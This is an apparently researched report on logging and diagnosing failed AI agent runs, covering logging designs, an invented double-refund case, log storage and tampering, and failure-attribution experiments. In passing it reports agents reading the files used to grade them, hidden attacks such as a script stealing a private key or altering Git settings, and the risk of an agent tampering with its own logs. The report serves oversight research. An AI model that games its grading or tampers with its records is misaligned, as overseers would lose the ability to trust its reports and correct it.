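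A sense of where errors are likely is the hardest thing to give a responder. Five participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues said that the mistakes they made while programming had shown them where to look later. The log of a single run can show where the agent retried a step or received an error, but not that a particular tool often returns outdated prices or that the agent tends to confuse two customers with similar names. To learn such things, a responder would need records of earlier failures or a warning from someone who knows about them.

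None of these studies gave outsiders one kind of knowledge at a time and measured how much each helped. It is therefore unclear which kind contributes most to the author's advantage, or how much of the gap a log that supplies the first three kinds would close.

### From code to agent runs

The argument for applying these results to agents depends on several premises, some with more evidence than others. The best supported is that people diagnose faults faster and more accurately in things they made themselves. Oertel and colleagues showed this for short programs with planted errors.

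It is less certain that reading an agent's log is similar enough to reading unfamiliar code for these results to apply. In both cases, the reader compares what happened with what should have happened and traces a symptom back to a cause. But unlike a program's source code, a log may be incomplete, and the cause of an agent's failure may lie in a web page or tool result that has since changed. These differences suggest that newcomers are at a greater disadvantage with agent logs. However, much of an agent's log is in ordinary language, which may be easier for a newcomer to follow than code. None of these experiments used agent logs, so the ratio of 2.7 is not an estimate for them.

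Another assumption in the argument is that nobody knows the run the way an author knows their own code. The person who launched it knows what they asked for and may have approved some of the actions, but probably knows less about the individual steps than the participants who generated code in a chat window. The study by Balepur and colleagues supports this, although it tested knowledge of finished code rather than of an agent's steps. The developer of the harness knows how the software around the model works, but not necessarily what the agent did in that run. If the agent ran on a schedule overnight, possibly nobody was following it.

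The remaining option is to ask the model. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) points out that a new session has no memory of earlier sessions, however recent, so starting the same model again does not bring back the session that made the decisions. If the responder gives the new session the log, it has to fill the same gaps as any other reader. Some harnesses keep notes from one run to the next, but somebody had to choose to keep those too. If the original session still exists, the responder can continue it and ask the model what it did, though compaction may have removed part of the history and the answer may be wrong.

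With ordinary software, a responder can often fill a gap in the documentation by asking the developer. After an agent run, information that nobody recorded may not exist anywhere. A missing log entry can therefore do more harm than a missing code comment, even if the gap between authors and non-authors is no larger for agents than for ordinary software.

### When an outsider has the advantage

Authors can also miss errors that an outsider might catch, because they share the assumptions that went into the work. The agent that waited 81 turns for "Alex Turner" to reply had a false assumption about where its question had gone, which a newcomer could have checked in a minute. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues could not test for this advantage of outsiders, because the planted errors did not come from misunderstandings by the code's authors.

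The clearest evidence for an outsider's advantage comes from language models. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, took wrong answers, such as that one plus one is three, and placed them either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Everything else stayed the same. Tsui tested 14 models that do not reason at length before answering, and compared how often they reached the right answer in each case:

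blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when the error is the user's)

The average blind spot was 64.5%, so the models corrected an error roughly a third as often when it appeared to be their own. They could correct such errors, since adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot. Presenting an error as someone else's helped much less with mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented those mistakes as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

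Tests of whether a model reviews work better in a fresh session have had mixed results. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same model look for them. The score combined the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A fresh session scored 28.6%, clearly better than the 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the fresh session's score. Song first reported that this difference was statistically significant, but withdrew that conclusion after excluding results whose origin could not be confirmed.

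*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used the same 150 errors to compare reviews by GPT-5.4 with reviews by fresh sessions of the original model. GPT-5.4 did not score significantly better, but the two models found partly different errors. One review by each found a combined 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence from the original model. The records for the original model lack its raw output, which makes all of these comparisons less certain.

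The models in these tests reviewed short answers, code and documents, whereas a responder is a person diagnosing a failed run. Still, the results suggest that being an outsider helps most when the fault is an assumption that the author never questioned. To use that advantage, a responder needs a log with enough detail to check the assumption. For example, suppose an agent meant to ask Alex Turner a question but messaged someone else. If the log entry reads only "asked Alex Turner", the responder will probably accept the mistake, but they can discover it if the entry also gives the identifier of the account that received the message.

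## What agent logging systems capture and what they leave out

A log contains a detail such as the recipient's account identifier only if a developer arranged to record it before the run began. Wang and colleagues surveyed 90 studies of agent logs and compared sixteen logging designs by where in a run each design records data, what data it keeps and how it obtains that data.

### Ten criteria for an agent log

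| Choice | Criterion | What meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Where to log | Execution | Events tied together as parts of one run or workflow |
| | Invocation | Individual calls to models and tools |
| | Communication | Messages and handovers between agents or system components |
| What to log | Execution context | The agents involved, their relations and their changing state |
| | Inputs and results | Prompts and responses, tool arguments and returned results |
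| | Runtime metadata | Times, delays, token counts, costs |
| | Reasoning | Plans or reasons that the agent wrote down |
| | Permissions | What the agent was allowed to do, and within what limits |
| How to log | Integrated instrumentation | Recording code inside the agent's own software |
| | Boundary interception | Recording at a tool, gateway, protocol or operating system |

A log can easily fail some of these criteria. One that lists every tool call with its time and a success code fails the criterion for inputs and results because it omits the content of each call. A prompt does not count as reasoning, and an agent's name does not count as permission information.

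Most of the designs record model and tool calls and link each call to its run, but they record links between agents less consistently. In the refund that failed over a misnamed field, a log of each agent's own calls would contain the mistake and the rejected call but not link them.

Fewer logging designs record reasoning or permissions than record inputs and outputs. Logging software can copy inputs and outputs as they pass through, but it can record reasoning only if the model writes some, and it has to get a record of the agent's permissions from whatever system grants them.

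*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) argues that the record should show the permissions in force at the moment of the action, because they may differ from those granted at deployment. It also calls for a policy layer outside the model to decide whether each action is allowed and to record that decision, the policy version, and any human approval.

When a log lacks the agent's reasoning, Watson, one of the systems in the survey, reconstructs a likely version from the agent's inputs and outputs. This reconstruction may be useful, but it is a guess and needs to be labelled as one for responders. Wang and colleagues conclude that whether a log is sufficient depends on the question people are using it to answer, not on its size. They suggest finding out which kinds of record are essential by withholding one kind at a time, as some experiments already do.

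The survey compares logging designs by their features but does not test whether one design helps people diagnose failures better than another. It also excludes industrial documentation that lacks technical detail, so commercial products may record more or less than the comparison suggests.

### The same format with different meanings

Developers often convert logs from different harnesses into one format so that one viewer or diagnosis tool can read them all. Wang and colleagues found that entries of the same type in such a format may not mean the same thing. Suppose two harnesses both record a refund with the status "ok". In one, "ok" means that the customer has the money, but in the other it means that the payment service accepted and queued the request. Both entries fit the format, and the people who built each harness know the difference, but a newcomer will probably read both as completed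 refunds.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines standard field names for logs of model and tool calls. The error type field can hold the provider's own error code, the name of a software exception or some other short identifier. The model provider field holds the recording software's best guess, because the same interface can give access to several companies' models. A correctly formatted entry could therefore lead a responder to blame the wrong company.

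Using a language model to do the conversion reduces the problem but does not remove it. Wang and colleagues describe one such system, FOAP, which handles changing formats better than fixed rules do, but its success rate fell as the events became more varied. FOAP also keeps the original entries, so readers can check the conversion. Wang and colleagues propose that developers agree on fixed meanings for core terms such as "message" and "delegation". Until they do, a short glossary stored with the log would help newcomers, though someone would have to keep it up to date.

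### AgentTrace records from inside the agent

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that adds logging to an agent without changes to the agent's own code. It works by replacing the agent's methods, the named operations that the rest of the program can call:

1. At startup, the developer passes the agent to the package, which puts a wrapper around each public method.
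2. When the program calls a method, the wrapper records a start event with the method's name, a summary of its arguments and the time.
3. The original method runs.
4. If the returned text contains a marked reasoning segment, the wrapper removes the segment from the answer and records it separately.
5. The wrapper records how long the method took and a summary of the result. If the method failed, it records the error and passes it on, so that the agent behaves as it would have without the wrapper.

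AlSayyad and colleagues distinguish three surfaces. The operational surface consists of the method records, the cognitive surface of the model's recorded reasoning, and the contextual surface of exchanges with outside systems. To capture these exchanges, the package modifies common Python libraries to record web requests, database queries and similar operations automatically. Every event carries a timestamp and shared identifiers, so a viewer can show a database query inside the method that caused it.

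This design places the model's reasoning next to the action that followed, which is hard to do from outside. But it stores summaries, such as the number of arguments and the type of result for a method call. A refund entry with only these details would not identify the customer. It is also unclear whether full prompts are kept. The general design includes raw prompts and completions, but the implementation's record format holds excerpts of thoughts, plans and reflections, with the model's name and token counts. A responder who had only the excerpts could not reconstruct the input context.

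Records of outside exchanges go mainly to a separate monitoring system, and copying them to local files is optional. A responder who receives only the files may therefore see that the agent called a method but not which address it contacted. A logging failure never stops the agent. This avoids the kind of stall that froze a server in one of the SNAFUcatchers incidents, but it means an entry may be missing. AlSayyad and colleagues give low overhead as a design goal but don't report measuring it or testing whether the logs help people find faults.

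### AgentSpy records from outside the agent

Wrappers inside a Python program cannot follow what happens when the agent starts a different program. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recording system calls, the requests every program must make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. This covers the agent and everything it starts, whether or not the agent reports it.

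Each run begins in a fresh virtual machine built from a fixed image. A manager program inside the machine installs what the task needs, then starts two recorders, one for system calls and one for network traffic. It runs the agent, stops the recorders and collects their files, which a controlling program then copies out of the machine. Because recording starts after setup and stops before collection, the log covers only the agent's run. The manager collects the files even if the agent crashes or runs out of time.

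In one test task, an agent had to find fabricated entries in a bibliography. Its trajectory recorded a single action, running a few lines of code, but the system record showed that the code connected to Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, 35 times to look up seven titles. Bühler and colleagues also give an example of a malicious script disguised as a routine update. The trajectory records one tool call that exited successfully, while the system calls show a program opening the user's private key and then connecting to an unknown host.

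Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test in all three runs, to see what ordinary tests miss. Two of the researchers flagged 16 combinations for activity unrelated to the task and 15 for reaching the result without some or all of the guidance supplied. In six cases, all with the same model, the agent had read the files used to grade it. The two researchers disagreed on only two of the 88 combinations.

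Understanding the agent's intent sometimes required the trajectory. In one run of the bibliography task, the system record showed that the agent had searched the web, but not why it had rejected three entries. The trajectory showed that the agent had found their identifiers suspicious and then failed to find close matches for their titles.

The system record also leaves out content. AgentSpy logs when an agent opens a file but skips most of the frequent read and write calls that follow. It can show that an agent contacted a payment company, but not whether the company made the payment, because that happens on a computer AgentSpy does not observe.

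AgentSpy can also check system calls against fixed rules. In a separate test, the rules caught 14 of 18 hidden attacks that agents carried out and raised no alarm in the other 32 runs. In all four missed attacks, a script added a malicious destination to the settings of Git, a version control system. The change would do harm only if the agent later uploaded code to that destination.

Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown from the recorders, but with ten runs in each condition they could have detected only a large one. All their measurements used one harness, Codex.

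| Question | AgentTrace | AgentSpy |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do, and in what order? | Yes, for wrapped methods | Yes, as programs, files and network connections |
| What text did the model receive? | In part | No |
| What reasons did the model write? | Yes, if its output marks them | No |
| What did a script do after the agent started it? | No | Yes |
| What settings and permissions were in force? | The model's name | Those of the virtual machine, and the agent's parameters |
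| Did a remote service complete the action? | Only a summary of its reply | No |

The two designs complement each other, but Wang and colleagues found few systems that combine inside and outside recording. The two kinds of record are hard to match. An operating system entry shows which program opened a file, but not which model decision led to it. If several agents share an account, the entry may not even show which agent was responsible. Matching is much easier if the harness gives each action an identifier and passes it along with the call.

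Boundary records can also come from outside the operating system. A gateway between agents and outside services can record which agent requested an action and under what authority. The service that carried out the action can record the result.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

A team that doesn't want to design its own log can follow OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. OpenTelemetry's May 2026 guide, *Inside the LLM Call*, shows the resulting trace of a coding assistant. A model-call span must include the operation name and the provider, and should include the model's name, where available, and the token counts. If an operation fails, its span must include the error type.

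By default, the spans contain no instructions, user messages or model outputs. Under the conventions, logging software should record this content only if someone turns that on, because it is sensitive and often large. Tool arguments and results are also optional, as are the definitions of the available tools, which should not be recorded by default because of their size.

A responder with a default trace can find a call that took 40 seconds or returned an error, but not a wrong decision in a run that completed normally. For example, the expenses agent that reimbursed a sightseeing tour would leave a trace that has the right spans but doesn't mention the tour.

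OpenTelemetry's conventions let a team put the content in the spans themselves, which suits testing or other settings where the volume is manageable and privacy is not an obstacle. For production, they recommend storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span, so that different people can have access to each. Logging software may also let users shorten long messages, which can remove the sentence that misled the model even though the message still fits the format.

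Some gaps remain even with every option turned on. No listed field for a model call or a tool call records the permissions in force. The field for a tool's result applies only if the call succeeded, so a call that timed out has an error type but no result. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes a field for the agent's version but requires it only if a version is available.

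The conventions are still changing. The official page for OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now contains only a notice that they have moved to their own repository. TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*, a software vendor's guide to the new repository, describes it as still in development and content capture as optional. Traces from different months may therefore use different field names, so each log should include the version of the conventions it follows.

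### An invented example of a refund paid twice

In this invented case, a shop's customer-service agent is working through a list of returned orders. Its standing instructions require it to complete every pending refund before closing the list.

| Step | What happens | What the model's input context then contains |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The agent calls the refund tool to return €80 for order 5512. The payment company pays, but its reply arrives after the tool has stopped waiting. | "Timed out, outcome unknown" |
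| 30 | The harness compacts the history. | "Order 5512: refund pending" |
| 31 | The agent calls the refund tool for order 5512 again, and the payment company pays another €80. | "Refund completed" |
| 47 | The agent compares the list of returns with the shop's balance. | "€80 missing" |

Suppose the log contains only the agent's outputs, its messages and tool calls. The responder finds two calls for the same refund and a shortfall of the same amount. They can't tell from the log whether the agent carelessly repeated the payment at step 31, which is the obvious diagnosis, or correctly retried a failed call, in which case the missing €80 has some other cause. The log also has no entry for the compaction, because the harness carried it out.

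If the log also includes the input contexts and the configuration, the responder can see that the tool returned a timeout at step 14 and that compaction changed the wording from "outcome unknown" to "refund pending" at step 30. The model's instructions were to complete pending refunds, so the second call was a reasonable response to the changed text. The original wording would have given the model a reason to check before paying again.

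The configuration also shows that the refund tool gives each call a new request number, so the payment company cannot recognise the second call as a repeat of the first. A responder who saw only the outputs might have told the agent to be more careful, which would not have changed the compaction or the tool.

The responder still doesn't know whether the refund at step 14 went through, because a timeout can happen either way. AgentTrace would record an error at that step, and AgentSpy would record a connection to the payment company, but neither would show whether the money moved.

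The payment company's own record lists two completed refunds for order 5512, the first a few seconds after the tool stopped waiting. The responder now knows the size of the loss, which payment to recover and why the shop's balance is wrong. They can also recommend that the tool check a refund's status after a timeout, which would have prevented the second payment regardless of what the compacted history contained.

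The payment record alone would not have been enough, because it contains two valid requests from the shop and no reason for either. The responder also needs a detail that appears in both records, here the order number, to match each payment to a step. If the shop had made hundreds of €80 refunds that day and the payment company had recorded only the amount and the shop's account, the match would have been much less certain.

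### The cost of storing every input

Understanding the refund example requires knowing what the model received at steps 14 and 31. The simplest way to preserve that is to store the full input context at every step, but this takes far more space than the run itself because each step's input repeats nearly everything from the steps before it.

Suppose a run has n steps and each adds k tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The input contains k tokens at step 1, 2k at step 2 and nk at step n. Storing all of them takes

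k + 2k + … + nk = k·n(n+1)/2 tokens.

For 200 steps of 1,000 tokens, the total is 20.1 million tokens. Storing only what each step added takes nk, or 200,000 tokens, about a hundredth as much. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the first total but only doubles the second.

In OpenTelemetry, the field for input messages holds the chat history sent to the model. If a team turns on content capture and the software fills in this field on every model-call span, each span repeats earlier messages, so the log grows faster than the conversation. A single value may also exceed the size that the monitoring system accepts.

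A log that records only additions to the model's input loses no information as long as each input is the previous one plus something new. The reader can rebuild the input at step 25 by joining the first 25 additions. This method fails after compaction, which removes earlier text from the input. In the refund example, joining the additions up to step 31 would restore "outcome unknown", which was no longer in the model's input, and the responder would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it. The log therefore needs a complete snapshot of the input immediately after each compaction.

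These snapshots take little storage. If the harness compacts the history of the 200-step run to 5,000 tokens after steps 50, 100 and 150, the three snapshots add 15,000 tokens, for a total of 215,000. Compaction also shortens the full inputs, so storing all of them would take 5.85 million tokens instead of 20.1 million. That is still about 27 times as much as storing only the additions and snapshots.

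Other changes also prevent a reader from rebuilding the full input if the log doesn't record them. In the survey of agent operations, Wang and colleagues describe frameworks that drop the oldest part of the history when space runs short, which may remove an important early instruction. A harness may also shorten a tool result or change the list of available tools mid-run. The log needs a new snapshot or an explicit record of the change each time. The harness can also store a fingerprint of every full input, which is a short code calculated from the text. If the rebuilt text gives a different code, the reader knows that something is missing.

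### Privacy, secrets, retention and tampering

Detailed logs can also expose private information. An agent's input context may contain a customer's address or medical history, which not everyone who runs the system needs to read. Separate storage with its own access rules, as OpenTelemetry recommends for production, protects this content. But it especially hinders a responder new to the system, who may have access to the trace but not to the messages and may need approval from someone who is asleep. An emergency access procedure that records each use would reduce the delay, but someone has to set it up and review it. The trace's references to the stored content must also still work when the responder needs them, and the April 2026 conventions had not yet defined a common way to record them.

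Anyone who can read a log could use the passwords and access keys in it. The OpenTelemetry conventions allow developers to add code that alters content before the software records it, and this code can remove secrets. It will miss secrets in formats its author did not expect, and it can also remove evidence. If an agent used the wrong customer's key, replacing every key with "removed" hides the mistake. Giving each key its own placeholder keeps the difference visible, but the team then has to protect the list that connects placeholders to keys. Boundary records need the same treatment, since a system like AgentSpy records the arguments of each command, which may include a password.

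Teams also delete old logs to save money and to limit what could leak, but some failures are discovered only after the logs are gone. The silent failures in Wu's study lasted up to 60 days. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that reached non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. The agency concerned heard of it on 10 September, 84 days later. If a log had covered either case, a team that kept logs for only 30 days could have deleted the relevant entries before the failure was discovered.

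One compromise is to delete most message content early but keep the configuration, tool calls, identifiers and compaction snapshots for longer. A late responder then lacks most of the inputs, and the snapshots may still contain personal data. Suspending deletion when someone reports a failure preserves whatever is left, but records of a failure that nobody has noticed can still be deleted.

Finally, the log may be altered. An agent on a user's machine typically has the user's privileges, which may include the right to edit its own log. AgentTrace only appends to its files, but another program can still change them unless the operating system makes them append-only. AgentSpy's recorders run in the same virtual machine as the agent, so an agent that gained administrator rights there might be able to interfere with the recorders before the controlling program copies the files out.

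Sending each entry immediately to a separate machine, under an account that the agent cannot use, makes tampering much harder. Each entry can also contain a fingerprint of the one before it, so that a later change or deletion breaks the sequence. The remote store is another service to pay for and keep running, and the fingerprints reveal a change but can't restore the original text. Deleting a customer's data for privacy reasons would also break the sequence, unless the team calculates the sequence from fingerprints of the content and stores the content separately.

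These measures are not worthwhile for every agent. Goli would ask for less evidence from an agent that summarises public documents than from one that moves money or changes records. The refund agent belongs in the second group, even though each of its payments is small.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit assessment, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

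As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in its summary, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

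Many coding and office agents will fall outside the Act's high-risk category. For most systems inside it, the Act does not explicitly require the log to contain the model's input contexts, so a company could comply and still leave a responder unable to explain a second refund.

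## Experiments that remove parts of the log

The refund example suggests that a responder needs the configuration and the model's inputs as well as its outputs, but one invented case can't show how much each helps. Experimenters can measure this by giving a diagnostician the complete logs of failed runs, then the same logs with some fields removed, and comparing how often the diagnostician finds the right cause. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with TraceElephant, a dataset of agent logs. The diagnosticians were language models, so the results apply only indirectly to human responders.

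### The TraceElephant logs

Chen and colleagues ran three agent systems on public test tasks and kept the logs of 220 failed runs. Of these, 85 came from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for every task, and 91 from Magentic-One, in which a coordinating agent directs a fixed team. Both systems answered questions that required web searches and other tools. The other 44 came from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. Its planning and tool-use modules count as separate components.

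To collect the logs, the researchers placed a program between each system and its language model. It copied every request and response, along with any tool calls it could observe. Each log contains three groups of fields:

- **Metadata** for the whole run: the task, the system's name, the agents with their prompts and tools, and a description of the architecture with its code.
- **Inputs** for each step: the complete input context, and which component received it.
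- **Outputs** for each step: what the component produced, and the raw record of any tool call, including its arguments, results and status.

The metadata covers the task and most of the configuration. The logs have no separate field for permissions and no boundary records, so the experiment can't show what either would add.

### Which step is decisive

Researchers score a diagnosis against a correct answer for each run, which consists of the responsible component and the decisive step. They do not all use the same rule to choose that step.

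One common rule looks for the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define it through an imagined experiment: replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the system continue. The decisive step is then

t* = min { t : correcting step t turns the failure into a success }.

TraceElephant uses the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

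t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }.

Chen and colleagues also consider each component's job. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 10, and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 12. Correcting step 10 would have prevented the failure, so the first rule selects step 10. TraceElephant selects step 12 because the run could still have recovered until the checker missed the error.

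In the refund example, the first rule selects step 14 because checking the refund's status after the timeout would have prevented the second payment. TraceElephant's rule selects step 31 if the agent was responsible for checking for an earlier payment before sending another. A responder can apply that rule only if the log records which component was responsible for that check.

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed multi-agent runs and looked for the origin of each failure, the earliest step at which the system's state deviated in a way that led to the failure. They treat this as a separate question from which step was decisive. Two careful responders can therefore agree on what happened but name different steps, so a diagnosis that names one step should state the rule used to choose it.

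It is hard to apply any of these rules just by reading a log, because a model that chooses partly by chance could continue in countless ways. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured a probability instead. They restarted a coding agent many times from different points in its own failed runs and counted how often it went on to succeed. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, the loss at that step is

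Δ(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t),

and the decisive step is the one with the largest loss. For example, suppose the agent has a 60% chance of success at the start, 50% after step 1, 10% after step 2 and none after step 3. The losses are 10, 40 and 10 percentage points, so step 2 is decisive and accounts for two thirds of the total.

This measure can attribute a failure to several steps or to none. On 28 of the 150 tasks, the agent failed all eight attempts, so its chance of success was probably too low at the start for any step to reduce it much. A responder who searches such a run for a faulty step may be wasting time, because the mistake may have been giving that task to that agent.

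### How far readers agree on the cause

Three people with at least a year's experience of building and debugging multi-agent systems labelled the TraceElephant runs. They first worked separately, using the complete logs, and marked the cases they were unsure of. They then discussed those cases until they agreed, and afterwards checked samples of one another's labels.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement in the independent round with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

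α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. For example, if annotators choosing at random would disagree on 90% of runs, an alpha of 0.64 would mean they disagreed on about 32%. A common guideline asks for at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions, so the first-round step labels fall slightly short of the lower threshold. Alpha can only be calculated from runs that received more than one independent label, and the paper does not say how many did. The final labels are unanimous, but annotators who have discussed a case may agree on an answer that another expert would reject.

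Readers of longer runs agreed less often. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students annotated failed runs with the help of machine-written activity summaries. Across 310 pairs of independent annotations, the students named the same role in 66.1% but the same step in only 40.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three outside experts reviewed 289 complete logs and could flag as many steps as they liked. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged only 16.2%, and 56.1% were flagged by just one. Some of this disagreement came from different ideas of how the system should have worked. If one reader expects an agent to search the web first and another accepts starting with code, they will disagree about whether an agent that started with code made a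 mistake. Stating the intended approach in the log could settle such disputes, though the experiment did not test this.

Agreement can be higher on narrower tasks. For *TrajAudit* (2026), two annotators labelled the earliest decisive step in coding-agent runs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (another measure of agreement corrected for chance). The researchers then corrected the labelled step in 30 runs and resumed the agent, which succeeded every time. This is good evidence that the labelled steps mattered, but correcting a different step might also have worked.

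Even when readers agree on which step caused a failure, they may be identifying a symptom. Shen and colleagues asked one person with a software engineering background to pick the decisive step in 30 of their failed runs, given only the task and the steps. The person's choice matched the measured decisive step in two runs. In ten, the person chose a step after the agent had already lost almost any chance of success. One reader is too few to establish a rate, but the result is a reason to look earlier in the log than the first obvious error.

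### Accuracy with fields removed

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, now an old model, in two ways. In the agentic method, the model could view the outputs of all the steps, open the input and output of any single step, and then submit an answer. In the all-at-once method, it received the entire log in one piece. Both methods also gave the model the correct answer to the original task, or told it whether the software tests had passed.

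| Log given to the model | Agentic: component | Agentic: step | All at once: component | All at once: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 66% | 30% | 62% | 28% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% | 55% | 21% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% | 54% | 18% |
| Without metadata or inputs | 54% | 17% | 51% | 16% |

The paper's headline figure is that full logs improve accuracy by up to 76%. This is the relative gain in naming the step, where accuracy rose from 17% to 30%, so the model found the right step in about 13 more runs out of every 100. The relative gain in naming the component was 22%, and Chen and colleagues conclude that naming the step is more sensitive to missing information. But accuracy in naming the component rose by 12 percentage points, so the number of additional correct diagnoses was almost the same.

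Inputs made the bigger difference of the two, because a log without them shows the order of events but not what information each component had when it acted.

Removing the metadata lowered the agentic method's step accuracy by 7 points and removing the inputs lowered it by 11, but removing both lowered it by only 13. One likely reason is that the inputs usually repeat the task and some of the instructions, so a reader who has them can recover part of the missing metadata. On these results, the inputs are the better choice if a team has room for only one of the two. The experiment did not remove the prompts, the list of tools and the system's code separately, so it is unclear which part of the metadata helped.

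Chen and colleagues also examined the 184 failures in an earlier dataset, Who&When, which records agents' outputs but not their inputs. They judged, without testing it with developers, that developers could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the failures. In one case, they reran the original system to restore the missing inputs, which largely resolved the ambiguity.

Even with the full log, the model named the wrong step in 70% of runs. In Magentic-One, early failures were the hardest to find. Accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. An early mistake may show no symptom until much later, as in the runs that Wang and colleagues analysed.

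### Re-running the system and knowing the right answer

Each TraceElephant log comes with a runnable copy of the system that produced it, so a diagnostician can test whether a suspected step caused the failure. The diagnosing model lists up to three suspect steps and what each should have produced. Software replays the run up to a suspect step, changes the input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checks whether the next three steps go as expected. The replay does not continue to the end of the run because many failures came from design flaws in the system that one correction would not overcome.

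Replay raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and component accuracy by less than one percentage point. The paper describes the step accuracy gain as a 10% improvement, which is again relative. The software-repair agent improved the most, from 29.6% to 34.1%.

All these figures come from tests in which the diagnostician knew the correct answer to the task, which a responder often doesn't. For example, a customer may complain that a report is wrong without knowing what it should have said. When Chen and colleagues withheld the correct answer, the agentic method's step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. Without the answer, replay added only 1.5 points, half its earlier gain. Finding out the correct result may help a responder more than arranging a replay.

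Replay can also be impractical. Shen and colleagues exactly reconstructed 70 of the 94 runs they tried, even though their agents worked in isolated environments without a network. The other 24 runs printed values that changed each time. Measuring how the chance of success changed during a run took an average of 331 restarts. A responder investigating the refund agent would need a simulated payment service, because replaying the run against the real one could send the money again.

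Access to a working environment can help with diagnosis. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested nine configurations of a system that diagnoses failures in software engineering tasks. Some received only text, others could also read files, and others could run code and tests in a sandbox. The configuration that agreed best with human annotators, with a kappa of about 0.83, used the sandbox. But it had to choose a category of failure, such as an error by the agent or a defect in the task, which is easier than finding one step among many.

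### Later experiments with newer models

In *ReCast*, Jin and colleagues tested newer models on 175 of the TraceElephant runs, without removing any fields. With simple prompting, three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, found the right step in 4% to 29% of runs. None of the three was among the strongest models available in late 2026, so the results do not show how well those would do.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) is the closest later equivalent to the TraceElephant experiment. It removed seven kinds of information, one at a time, and tested five frontier models. The logs came from an artificial workflow that has to update a particular record. Zhu and Pu planted a reference to the wrong record at one step. Several steps later, another component looked up the reference and updated the wrong record, and a final check detected the mismatch.

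With the full log, the models found the step with the planted reference in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. When Zhu and Pu removed the content of the decisions, meaning the reference chosen at each step, accuracy fell to zero for every model. Accuracy fell that far partly because of the experiment's design. The faulty logs came in pairs that differed only in where the wrong reference entered, so without the decisions, the two logs in a pair were identical.

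Accuracy also fell, sharply for some models, when the log no longer showed which record each reference stood for. The wrong reference was itself valid, so only someone who knew which record it stood for could see that it did not fit the task. A responder new to a system has a similar problem when a log uses internal names without a glossary.

Zhu and Pu also tested a reduced log containing only generic fields that fit OpenTelemetry's conventions, such as component names, statuses and the links between events. The models still recognised almost every failure but found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. The selection was deliberately narrow and left out other information that OpenTelemetry can hold.

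A third experiment removed the text in which an agent gives its reasons. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 the logs of 311 runs of a text game, each with one planted error. The models found the error in 56% to 59% of runs when the logs included the reasoning. Removing it lowered those rates by 42 to 46 percentage points.

That loss probably exaggerates the value of reasoning text in real failures. A simple program that examined the words of each step on its own, without considering the task, found the error in all 311 runs, so planting the errors had evidently left recognisable wording. In a different dataset, a similar program found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. The TraceElephant failures arose naturally, so that experiment is more relevant to real incidents, even though it used older models.

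### From language models to human responders

None of these experiments measured how well people could diagnose a failure from a log with fields removed. *AgentStepper* (2026) tested twelve people, but it compared ways of viewing agent runs rather than logs with different contents. Any argument that the results apply to people therefore depends on why the missing fields mattered.

Every reader needs certain information, and the paired logs in Zhu and Pu's experiment are an extreme example. The general finding that some failures can't be explained when inputs are missing should therefore hold for people too.

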